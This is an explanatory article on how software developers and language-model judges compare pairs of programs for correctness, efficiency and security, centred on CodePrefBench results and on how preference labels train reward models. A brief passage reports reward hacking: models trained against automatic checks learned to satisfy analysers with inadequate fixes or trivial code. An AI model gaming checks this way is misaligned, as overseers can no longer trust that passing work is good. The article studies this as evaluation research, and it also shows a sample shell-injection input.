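# Human and model preferences between pieces of code: correctness, efficiency and security, and where human raters fall short

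## What does it mean to prefer one piece of code to another?

A code preference is a judgment that one of two programs answering the same request is better than the other. Developers make such judgments when they review each other's work, and AI companies pay for large numbers of them to train and compare language models that write code. Researchers can check some of the raters' judgments by machine, which they cannot do for most judgments about essays or poems. Tests can show that a program returns wrong answers, and measurements can show which of two programs runs faster.

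Take two short Python functions that look up a running process by its number:

```python
# Program A
def process_info(pid):
    return os.popen(f"ps -p {pid}").read()

# Program B
def process_info(pid):
    result = subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid], capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

Both programs return the same text for the input "412", but they can behave differently when a stranger controls the input. Program A pastes the input into a command line and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If someone enters `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number, the shell runs that command and deletes the files in the folder. Program B starts `ps` directly, without a shell, so the same input is treated as an invalid process number.

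Which program a rater should choose depends on the question. B is safer, but a developer might reasonably prefer A for a throwaway script that nobody else will run, because it is shorter. The pair follows an example from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 1,364 such choices. Developers beat language models at picking correct code but did worse than the best models at picking faster and safer code.

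### Functional and non-functional objectives

Functional correctness means that a program does what the request asked. A non-functional objective is any other quality someone might want from the code, such as speed, memory use, security or readability. Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition lists nine characteristics of software quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, applies four of them to source code: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security.

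Papers differ on which requirements they call functional and which non-functional. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, classify speed as functional and instruction-following as non-functional. Kadam treats both speed and security as non-functional, as do Liu and colleagues. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because a slow program still performs its function.

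Programs that pass their tests can differ greatly in security and efficiency. Kadam cites one benchmark, BaxBench, in which attacks succeeded against around half of each model's *correct* server programs, and another, EffiBench, in which GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written ones. In Kadam's experiments with thirteen current models, more capable models wrote more secure code but not more efficient code. On realistic tasks involving whole code repositories, the strongest models still wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. Tests of correctness have also become much less useful for ranking models. By September 2026, the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, the most cited test of repository-level coding.

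Correctness is worth studying even if the interesting differences lie elsewhere, partly because the other qualities depend on it. Practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) described correctness as a prerequisite, and Kadam measures it as a control because a technique that makes code faster but breaks it is not an improvement. Correctness also provides a useful comparison when evaluating raters. If the same developers, working in the same format, judged correctness well and security badly, laziness or a general inability to read code would be a poor explanation, and we would look for a cause specific to security.

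### How a label changes a model

Preferences shape models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions.

A preference pair is two programs that a model writes for the same instruction. An annotator, usually a software developer for code, picks one, and that choice is the label. Companies ask for comparisons because comparing is easier than writing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people can often rank two answers when they would struggle to produce an ideal one.

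The labels then train a second model, the reward model, which reads an instruction and a program and returns a single number as a score. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two programs. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of two points gives about 88%, and a lead of four gives about 98%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

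Suppose the reward model already scores the safe Program B two points above Program A, and the annotator wrongly picks A. The formula gave that choice a probability of only 12%, so training raises A's score and lowers B's by a large amount. Because the scores depend on features that many programs share, other programs that pass user input to a shell may now score a little higher too.

In the last step, the original model writes many new programs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No annotator sees these programs, so the scores depend on the reward model, including any mistakes it learned from the annotators. Some methods use no reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the code-writing model directly on the labeled pairs.

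A preference label carries very little information. Some annotation forms offer an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. That signal doesn't record how much better the preferred program was, or why. The preferred program may not be good, since the rater only compared it with one alternative, and both may be wrong.

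For code, then, a preference depends heavily on the question the rater is asked, because a rater asked only which program is "better" has to guess which quality counts. Liu and colleagues define the task as an instruction, two candidate programs and, optionally, a criterion that states which quality to judge. When they removed the criterion from the prompts of two models they had trained as judges, accuracy on security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other.

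### Three sources of labels

A preference label can come from running the code, asking people or asking a model. Liu and colleagues call all three proxies, and each is prone to different errors.

A computer can compare two programs by running both on test inputs and checking the results, or by measuring how much work each one does. Static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it, are also automatic. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that such methods are attractive because they give cheap feedback without involving a person. Where a good test exists, developers can use its result as the reward instead of using a reward model, a method that Lambert and his collaborators named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

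The main effort in testing code is getting it to run. A program may be an unfinished fragment, or need a graphics processor and exact versions of a dozen libraries. In some datasets of whole repositories, the stored environments take up terabytes. Tests also cover only what their author thought to check. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) lists speed and readability among the things that passing tests can miss. Models trained against automatic checks can also learn to game them. Kadam reviews results in which fixes satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers, and others in which models learned to emit trivial code.

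**Asking people.** People can compare code without a working environment and can judge any quality, including those nobody has written a test for. But they are slow. The developers who labelled CodePrefBench spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair. With three developers per pair, each pair took 23.4 person-minutes and cost about $6.10. Liu and colleagues based that figure on California's minimum wage, so experienced programmers would cost more. At those rates, human labels for the 62,236 pairs in their own training data would have taken about 24,000 hours and cost about $380,000.

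People's own tastes and gaps in knowledge also affect their preferences. Liu and colleagues asked developers which of two programs they would use, this time without specific criteria. The study started from 309 coding tasks and ended with 145 pairs on which the three annotators did not conflict.

**Asking a model.** A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to say which of two programs is better. Lambert puts the price of one such label at under a cent, compared with $1 to more than $10 for a human label. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that model judges are appealing when tests are missing or incomplete. However, they may favour answers that resemble their own writing. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examines how cues in the prompt can also change a judge's verdict on the same two candidates in code generation, code repair and unit tests.

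Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", and model-made preference data is the reverse. Averaging over enough annotators removes noise but not bias. Human judgments of code don't always fit this rule. When Liu and colleagues showed three developers the original of the process-lookup pair, all three preferred the version open to attack. On another pair, the instruction asked for a count of certain *lower-case* letters, and all three missed the word. A majority vote would not have corrected either mistake, because all three developers made it. These two hand-picked cases don't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that human error on code can be systematic.

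### Three kinds of "wrong" label

To decide whether a label is wrong, a study needs an oracle, which is an independent check, such as a run of tests, that fixes the right answer for a pair. The study treats the oracle's answers as the ground truth, meaning the correct labels. A rater is suboptimal on a stated criterion when the oracle disagrees with the rater's choice. This deliberately narrow definition applies only when someone has stated a criterion, and it doesn't cover whether the choice was sensible overall. Faults in the oracle can also cause a rater to be misjudged.

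When an oracle can supply a label, there is little need to pay people for it. Testing people against the oracle is still useful because it shows how far to trust their judgment on the many programs that are hard to run or scan.

Over a set of pairs, the usual summary is preference accuracy, the share on which the rater matches the ground truth. Raters may also declare a tie, meaning that neither program is better, and Liu and colleagues give a tie half a point:

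accuracy = (correct choices + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

A low score can have at least three different causes. Suppose one developer answers "no difference" on all of 100 pairs, and another picks the safe program 50 times and the dangerous one 50 times. If a tie counts as half, both score 50%, but the first has contributed nothing to a training set, while the second has given it reversed labels for half of the pairs.

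A rater may choose the worse code thinking it is better. The three developers who preferred the exposed process lookup made this mistake if they were trying to answer the question about security. Training on such a label pushes the reward model toward preferring worse code.

A rater may see no difference between two programs even when one is flawed. In one CodePrefBench pair, one program fails when the input is zero, and the annotators could not separate the two because they had not considered that case. A tie names no winner, so the formula above cannot use it. The model learns nothing false from the tie, but training does not penalize the flaw.

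A rater may also see the difference but care more about something else. Practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* accepted that efficiency and security were important, yet consistently put maintainability first. A developer with those priorities could pick the slower of two programs because colleagues will find it easier to change. That choice is an error if the developer was asked which program is faster, because it answers a different question, but not if they were asked which one they would use. Annotators do not necessarily keep the two questions separate. Lambert lists it as an open problem whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

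In preference data, a tie looks different from a choice, but choosing flawed code by mistake looks the same as choosing it as a deliberate trade-off. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask raters whether they noticed the flaw before they chose.

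## How are correctness, efficiency and security measured?

CodePrefBench takes its measures of correctness, efficiency and security from three earlier benchmarks of AI-written code. Liu and colleagues turned Python tasks from each benchmark into pairs of programs in which one is clearly better.

| Property | Pairs | Better program | Worse program | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Human-written solution | Model's failed attempt | Running tests |
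| Efficiency | 352 | Faster solution to a task | Slower solution to the same task | Counting processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | GPT-4o's repair of the flawed code | Flawed code from open-source projects | Static analyser |

The remaining 145 pairs are the general-preference ones, for which no machine check exists.

### Correctness

The correctness pairs come from EvalPlus, a testing framework introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus adds many test inputs to existing collections of short programming exercises, such as HumanEval and MBPP. A language model proposes some of these inputs, and a program creates others by slightly changing existing ones. Kadam reports that EvalPlus multiplied the number of HumanEval tests by 80. Pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% and the ranking of models changed, so a lot of incorrect code had been passing the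 original tests.

Liu and colleagues formed up to two pairs of programs for each of 164 extended HumanEval tasks and 378 extended MBPP tasks. Each pair matched the human-written reference solution with a model's program that had failed the tests. The 542 tasks produced fewer than the maximum of 1,084 pairs because models made no usable mistakes on some of the easy ones.

A test suite can miss a bug even in a very short program. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) compares a slow but correct algorithm with a fast but wrong one, the Fermat primality test. Simple versions of the two look like this:

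```python
# Tries every possible divisor: correct but slow
def is_prime_naive(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % d != 0 for d in range(2, n))

# Fermat test: fast but sometimes wrong
def is_prime_fermat(n):
    return n == 2 or (n > 2 and pow(2, n - 1, n) == 1)
```

The second program divides 2^(n−1) by n and checks whether the remainder is 1. The remainder is 1 for every odd prime, but also for a few numbers that are not prime. Only three of these are below 1,000 (341, 561 and 645). Ten random inputs from that range have about a 3% chance of including one, so the wrong program would nearly always pass. In the paper's comparison, random tests exposed neither the wrong program nor the slow one, while test generators written by experts exposed both.

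Passing a test suite is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct, but failing a single valid test proves that it is wrong. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) call code that passes its tests "functionally plausible" instead of correct. This asymmetry helps CodePrefBench because the worse program in each pair has failed a test, so a bug that the tests missed would matter only if it were in the human-written reference.

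A faulty test could still produce a wrong label, for example by demanding behaviour that the instruction never mentioned. Kadam describes an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably far lower for EvalPlus's short exercises, because it is much harder to state exactly what a program should do when a task involves a whole repository. Tests also tend to use well-formed inputs. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that tests can miss what a program does when a caller breaks the stated rules.

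### Efficiency

The efficiency pairs come from EvalPerf, which *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) introduced. Its developers took the extended HumanEval and MBPP tasks and sampled 50 solutions per task from each of 21 open models. They used a language model to write programs that generate demanding inputs, and counted the processor instructions each correct solution needed. Filtering out unsuitable tasks left 121, each with reference solutions ranked by speed. Liu and colleagues sampled pairs from each ranking at a step size of three, which avoids comparing neighbours that perform almost equally.

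A processor instruction is one elementary operation, such as adding two numbers. Instruction counts vary less between runs than running time, which changes with whatever else the computer is doing. Kadam cites an experiment in which running time varied by 12% between runs of the same program and the instruction count by only 0.03%. A program that is 5% faster could easily appear slower in a single timed comparison, but its advantage would be clear from the instruction counts. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) also prefers instruction counts, and averages them over five runs to reduce noise.

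The choice of input matters more than the remaining noise. For example, a faster version of the slow prime checker above stops looking for divisors at the square root of n. Given 1,000,000, both versions stop after one division because the number is even. Given 1,000,003, which is prime, the slow version does about a million divisions and the faster one about a thousand. Half of all whole numbers are even, so casual testing would often show no difference, which is why EvalPerf uses demanding inputs.

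For some pairs, however, which program is faster depends on the input. Liu and colleagues describe one program that looks for repeated items in a list. It copies part of the list at each step, which is wasteful, but it stops as soon as it finds a repeat. When a repeat appears near the start, stopping early saves more time than the copying wastes. On a list with no repeats, the program would do all the copying without stopping early. Raters don't see the input used for the measurement, so a developer who imagines a different kind of list could reasonably give a different answer.

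Benchmark makers can also label a solution "fast" on weak evidence. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) traces where the supposedly faster solutions in four benchmarks came from. EffiBench's, for example, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Mercury's from past submissions to the coding site LeetCode. Kadam reports that when 1,538 tasks from benchmarks including EffiBench, Mercury, EvalPerf and ENAMEL were re-run 30 times, only 6.11% of the "fast" solutions were significantly faster than the standard ones under the tests provided. This shows that an efficiency label is only as reliable as the test inputs behind it. The figure is not an error rate for CodePrefBench, which pairs solutions that EvalPerf had already separated by measured performance.

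The ranking can also depend on the machine. An instruction count treats all instructions alike, although fetching data from main memory can take much longer than an addition. Kadam describes a study that replayed expert-written speed improvements to large repositories on four types of machine and judged them by running time. In one benchmark, only 11 of 140 improvements met the benchmark's own validity rules every time, and in another, 411 of 498 did. But for short functions with different algorithms, like the two prime checkers, the order would probably be the same on any ordinary computer.

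### Security

The security pairs come from CyberSecEval, a Meta benchmark introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). Its static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, searches the text of a program for risky patterns. The detector's 189 rules cover 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over open-source code and built test cases around the lines it flagged. They say it looks for insecure practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, so a flagged line may be harmless in context.

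Liu and colleagues started with 351 flagged pieces of Python. They asked GPT-4o to repair each one, ran the analyser again to confirm the repair, and ended up with 207 pairs. They describe no other checks on the repaired programs, such as testing whether they still worked.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their detector by labelling 50 model-written outputs per language by hand. Its precision was 96%, meaning that 96 of every 100 programs it flagged were insecure. Its recall was 79%, so it missed 21 of every 100 insecure programs. In a CodePrefBench pair, a false alarm would mean that the program labelled flawed is harmless, while a miss would leave a flaw in the program labelled secure.

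We can't calculate the second kind of error without knowing how often GPT-4o's repairs failed. If 30 of every 100 repairs were still flawed, a detector with 79% recall would catch about 24 and miss 6, so roughly 8% of the "secure" programs that passed would be insecure. The real share could be higher or lower, and the second scan selects for repairs that happen to avoid the detector's patterns.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that the detector still flagged only 562 of CyberSecEval's 1,916 vulnerable samples when run again. Peng and colleagues blame the failures on syntax errors and missing dependencies in the extracted snippets, although Bhatt and colleagues had designed the detector to handle incomplete code. This is compatible with the 96% figure, because a detector can be right about nearly everything it flags and still fail to flag the same code out of context. Kadam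 points out that neither number comes from an independent audit.

Other analysers miss flaws too, as CyberSecEval's detector does. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, found the flaw researchers were looking for in 18.46% of a set of programs written by GitHub Copilot, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Analysers' results also differ from each other. In one comparison that Kadam cites, the analyser Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same ones.

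Peng and colleagues use a CodeQL rule about web addresses to show how such errors arise. Suppose a program should only redirect users to `https://example.com`, and checks that the address starts with that text. An attacker can get past the check with `https://example.com.attacker.net`. The CodeQL rule searches for three common ways of writing this mistake, including Python's `startswith`. Peng and colleagues wrote slightly different insecure versions that the rule missed, and a secure version that it wrongly flagged.

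Researchers usually discover these errors by having people read the code. Bhatt and colleagues did this for their detector, and *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used a manual review of 1,080 programs as the ground truth for judging CodeQL and Semgrep, another analyser. So when CodePrefBench counts a scanner's result against a developer, we trust the scanner largely because other people, looking specifically for security flaws, agreed with it.

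### Testing security by attack

Security can also be tested by running the program and attacking it, rather than scanning its code. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in five programming languages, each with functional tests and security tests. One kind of security test gives the program an input designed to make it run for a very long time, and fails it if it doesn't finish within a time limit. Another uses a tool that reports when a C program reads memory it shouldn't.

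Each task also comes with a secure solution and at least one insecure one. All of them pass the functional tests, but only the secure one passes the security tests. Matching a secure solution with an insecure one would make better preference pairs than CodePrefBench's, because running the code has shown that both programs work and that one is open to a particular attack.

Testing correctness and security together prevents a program from scoring well by doing nothing. A security scanner would approve an empty function because it has no vulnerabilities. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two kinds of check gave opposite results for SafeCoder, a training method meant to make models write safer code. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, SafeCoder raised the pass rate on CyberSecEval from 61.9% to 70.8%. On CWEval's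 C and C++ tasks, however, the share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2%. Peng and colleagues, who saw a similar drop with another model, suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

The same problem could affect a CodePrefBench pair. If GPT-4o removed a useful feature along with the dangerous line, the scanner's result would still favour the repair. A developer who noticed the missing feature and preferred the original would be marked wrong.

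Attack-based tests share the limits of functional tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to test 380,800 programs from 32 models. They define "secure" as passing a set of targeted security tests, so a program could pass and still have a flaw those tests don't target.

### Choices that shape the pairs

Liu and colleagues left out pairs without a clear winner because such pairs are ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that "no difference" is never the right answer. The remaining pairs therefore don't test whether a rater can recognise equal programs, or penalise the overconfidence of a rater who always picks a side. Both limitations matter for ordinary preference data, where two attempts by the same model may be nearly identical.

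Liu and colleagues also removed comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers, from the code in the three checkable parts. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but they can affect a judge's choice. When the team put the comments back for two models trained without them, accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem right. Comments can also reveal the answer. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, found that many of CyberSecEval's code-completion prompts had comments referring to insecure practices, and that removing them improved models' results by at least 12%. Removing comments does make the code somewhat less realistic, since developers normally use them to work out what code is for.

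Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the security instructions to be more general, so that they didn't favour either program. A language model had written CyberSecEval's original instructions by describing the insecure code, so they sometimes required the flaw. One specified a "SHA1 hash". A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and SHA-1 is an old one that is much less safe than its successor, SHA-256. With the original instruction, the model DeepSeek V2.5 chose the SHA-1 program, which was insecure but followed the instruction.

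Rewriting the instruction in general terms made the question fairer, but it also changed the right answer. Someone who needs to match fingerprints from an old system has to use SHA-1, so the "secure" program would be wrong for them. The general instruction removes this conflict between security and correctness, which developers would still face in real work.

In the correctness pairs, a person wrote the correct program and a model wrote the wrong one, whereas in the security pairs, a model wrote the safe program and the flawed one came from open-source projects. If model judges favour code that resembles their own, they would score lower on correctness and higher on security, and their results are consistent with this. CodePrefBench has no pairs with the roles reversed, so it can't be used to measure how much this preference contributed. The preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation,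 because the best model judges still beat the developers on efficiency, where the solutions came from EvalPerf and were written by models.

### Newer benchmarks

Kadam's review sorts code benchmarks into three generations. The first, which includes the extended HumanEval and MBPP, tests only correctness. The second, from 2022 to 2024, includes EvalPerf and adds a single quality check to short tasks. The third, since 2025, covers whole repositories and agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. CodePrefBench draws on the first two generations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that short, self-contained programs may not represent practical work.

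Newer security benchmarks, including BaxBench, mostly test both whether code works and whether it is secure. On SusVibes, which uses tasks from real repositories, 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. Another recent benchmark has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and the strongest of six leading agents wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks.

Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues introduced in 2026, extends preference testing in another direction. It has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and uses five criteria:

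- functional correctness
- execution efficiency
- memory efficiency
- readability and maintainability
- security

Splitting efficiency in two is useful because a program can often save time by storing more in memory.

The pairs come from 13 datasets, some of which already existed. To fill the gaps, Paul and colleagues mined GitHub for commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. They used single-file changes that projects had accepted, and treated each as an implicit preference for the new version over the old. This lets a benchmark cover a much wider range of code, because tests need programs that run on their own, which Paul and colleagues say are very rare in practice, and analysers can miss flaws that depend on the surrounding project.

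A commit, however, records what a developer chose. Developers may describe a change as a speed improvement without measuring it, and a change that fixes one vulnerability may introduce another. If developers systematically misjudge speed or security, labels from commits can contain the same mistakes. Such labels are useful for predicting what developers will accept, but they are poorly suited to testing whether developers' judgments are correct.

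### Does efficiency have a verifiable answer?

Liu and colleagues treat correctness, efficiency and security as equally verifiable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead separates preferences that have an "objectively verifiable" best solution from those that don't. It puts correctness, security and freedom from code smells (signs of poor structure) in the first group, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in the second, since there may always be a faster program that nobody has found.

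Yin and colleagues built their efficiency pairs using much the same method as EvalPerf. They collected correct solutions to 4,500 programming problems, counted the processor instructions each one used, and paired the most and least efficient solutions to each problem, which gave them 3,358 pairs with a measured winner. Building such pairs only requires finding the faster of two programs, which is a different task from finding the fastest possible program. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) likewise calls "fast" code "inherently relative", and so compares solutions within a group instead of against one supposedly ideal version.

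Security is harder to classify as verifiable. Programming puzzles rarely involve security, so Yin and colleagues inserted known vulnerabilities into working solutions and paired the altered programs with clean ones. They know reliably which program in each pair is worse, but not that the clean one is the best possible, because neither scanners nor attack tests can rule out every other flaw. For comparing two programs, an instruction count on a fixed input is more dependable than a clean security scan.

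The distinction affects how a label should be used in training. A model can learn by imitating the preferred program if that program is already as good as possible, but if it is only the faster of two, imitation alone does not train the model to find a faster one. For this reason, Yin and colleagues recommend different training methods for the two groups.

What counts as a human error depends on the property being measured. Picking a program that fails a valid test is always a mistake, but picking the slower program is a mistake only for the inputs and machine used in the measurement. A fair test of human judgment about speed would therefore tell developers which inputs and machine were used.

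## What happened when developers and models judged the same pairs?

To compare people with models, Liu and colleagues assembled 18 software developers. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. In Python, 43% rated themselves advanced and the rest chose a middle level. The results therefore describe generalists whom a company might hire to label code, rather than specialists in security or performance.

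Three developers judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human answer. A panel should do better than one person, because the other two can outvote a developer who is careless. If each developer were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Labels in a training set with one annotator per pair would therefore probably be less accurate than the human scores below.

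Developers took an average of 7.8 minutes per judgment, with correctness pairs averaging 6.8 minutes and efficiency and security pairs about 9. About one judgment in a hundred took longer than 26 minutes. Three developers judged each of the 1,219 pairs with a checkable answer, which took roughly 475 hours in total, or 26 hours for each of the 18 developers if they shared the work equally. Three developers cost $6.10 per pair, while Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest models in the comparison, cost roughly six cents.

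The developers also rated their confidence. They chose "very high" for 31.8% of correctness judgments, 19.2% of security judgments and 11.3% of efficiency judgments, and "high" for all the others. In their notes, some explained that they could check correctness by testing a program by hand, while efficiency and security were harder to assess without specialist knowledge.

### The scores

Besides the developers, Liu and colleagues tested ten larger models and four small ones. The table compares the developers with the larger models.

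| Property | Developers | Range of the ten larger models | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 55.4–68.9% | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 76.0–81.2% | Mistral Large 2 |
| Security | 59.7% | 71.3–99.5% | Mistral Large 2 |

The developers beat every model on correctness, but all ten larger models beat the developers on efficiency and security. The small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, did little better than guessing on correctness. Liu and colleagues express some of these gaps as ratios, which makes them look larger. For example, the developers scored 84.9% on correctness and the best model scored 68.9%, and the paper reports this gap of 16 percentage points as the developers outperforming the model by 23%.

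All of these models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5, date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Their scores are out of date, so the 68.9% figure doesn't show how well a current model can recognise correct code. The human scores should stay accurate for longer, since generalist programmers probably read short Python functions about as well as they did in 2024.

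The near-perfect security scores in 2024 reflected how easy the pairs were as much as how well the models judged them. Liu and colleagues call the security set "relatively much easier" because most models nearly reached the maximum. In 2026, Paul and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested more than 50 reward models on code in eight languages, much of it from real projects. Those models had limited ability to judge anything except functional correctness. The two results don't contradict each other, because reward models and prompted judges are different kinds of rater. Still, the CodePrefBench scores don't show that models are generally better at judging security than correctness.

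Across the three properties, the developers averaged 73.2% and the two best models averaged 82.2%, but the models' lead comes entirely from security. On correctness and efficiency alone, the developers averaged 79.9% and the best model 73.6%. The developers' low security score is almost entirely due to ties.

### Right, tied and wrong

A tie earns half a point, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. Liu and colleagues print half the share of tied pairs in brackets beside each score, so the developers' security result appears as 59.7 (±37.0). Despite the ± sign, the bracketed figure does not measure statistical uncertainty.

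With these two numbers we can work out how often a rater was right, tied or wrong. If S is the score and b the bracketed figure, both in percent, then:

- tied = 2b
- right = S − b
- wrong = 100 − S − b

For the developers on security, this gives 74.0% tied, 22.7% right and 3.3% wrong. Liu and colleagues separately report 73.9% tied, which matches apart from rounding. The counts below are the percentages multiplied by the number of pairs. Because the percentages are rounded, some counts may be off by one or two.

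| Property | Rater | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (660 pairs) | Developers | 498 | 124 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1-405B | 437 | 36 | 187 |
| Efficiency (352 pairs) | Developers | 245 | 37 | 70 |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 285 | 2 | 65 |
| Security (207 pairs) | Developers | 47 | 153 | 7 |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 206 | 0 | 1 |

Developers chose the vulnerable program in only about 7 of the 207 security pairs, although their score of 59.7% could be misread as meaning about four in ten. They picked a side in just 54 pairs and chose the secure program in 47 of them (87%). Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The rate might be lower for the pairs they left tied, if those were harder.

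The developers' advantage on correctness was larger than it appears from the scores. Llama-3.1-405B chose the faulty program about 187 times, nearly five times as often as the developers did. When the developers judged one program more correct than the other, they were right 93% of the time.

By this measure, the developers did worst on efficiency. They chose the slower program in about one pair in five, the faulty program in one in 17, and the vulnerable program in one in 30. If their labels were used to train a model, most of the reversed labels would therefore be among the efficiency pairs, even though the developers' lowest score was for security.

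The small model Gemma-2-9B shows how far a score can drift from the number of mistakes. It scored 52.7% on security, below the developers, with 47.3 in brackets. By the same arithmetic, it declared a tie on about 196 of the 207 pairs and chose the secure program in the other 11, so it never chose a vulnerable program at all. (The paper's text gives its share of ties as 47.3%, apparently by overlooking that the bracketed figure is only half.)

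People do not normally declare ties as often as the developers did on security. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Ties made up 11.4% of votes for a typical pair of models, and less than 22.9% for nine pairs in ten. The developers' tie rates of 10.6% on efficiency and 18.8% on correctness are within this range, but their rate of 73.9% on security is far above it. Chatbot Arena users mostly declared ties when the two models were about equally good, whereas every security pair had a flaw that the scanner flagged in only one of the programs.

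Majority voting could explain some of the excess ties, because it amplifies the most common answer. If each developer had independently declared a tie two times in three, the majority vote would have produced ties on 74% of pairs. But an individual rate of two in three is still several times the usual tie rate on Chatbot Arena.

### How many tasks remained "unsolved"?

Liu and colleagues summarise the human results as "15.1∼40.3% of tasks remain unsolved" despite 23.4 person-minutes of work on each. *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the paper, repeats the claim with rounded figures. These percentages are 100 minus the score, so they count all the wrong choices and half the ties. The 40.3% for security therefore does not correspond to a particular set of about 83 unsolved pairs out of 207.

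"Unsolved" could be defined more clearly in two ways. It could mean that the developers did not choose the better program, which happened for 25% of pairs on correctness, 30% on efficiency and 77% on security. Or it could mean that they chose the worse program, which happened for 6%, 20% and 3%. Security has the highest share under the first definition and the lowest under the second. The first matters to someone who needs a usable label for every pair, and the second to someone worried about training a model on reversed labels.

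The scoring rule affects the size of the gaps but can't change who came first. If every tie counted as correct, the most generous rule possible, the developers would reach 80.1% on efficiency and 96.6% on security, and Mistral Large 2 would still be ahead on both. On correctness, the developers would still lead Llama-3.1-405B by 75.5% to 71.7% even if all their ties counted as wrong and all of the model's ties counted as right.

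### How solid is the efficiency result?

The ranking is closest on efficiency. Mistral Large 2 scored 6.3 points higher than the developers, but it chose the slower program in about 65 pairs (18.5%) and they did so in about 70 (19.9%). The developers' five extra mistakes account for about 1.4 points of the gap. The other 5 points come from their 35 extra ties, each of which counted as half a correct choice.

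This means that the model got some information from pairs on which the developers had no opinion. The scoring rule wasn't unfair to the developers, because a coin toss would have earned them the same half point on average. If we ignore ties, the developers were right on 77.8% of the pairs they decided and the model on 81.4%, a gap of 3.6 points. The developers' figure may still be slightly high, since they could leave out the pairs they found hardest.

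Next, how much of the gap could be luck? CodePrefBench has 352 efficiency pairs, and a different 352 would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this kind of uncertainty. The standard error of an average score is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on individual pairs and n is the number of pairs. For the developers, s is about 0.40, so the standard error is 0.40/√352, or 2.1 percentage points. Mistral Large 2's is about the same. For the difference between two scores, the errors combine as √(2.1² + 2.1²), which is 3.0 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about half a point to 12 points in the model's favour.

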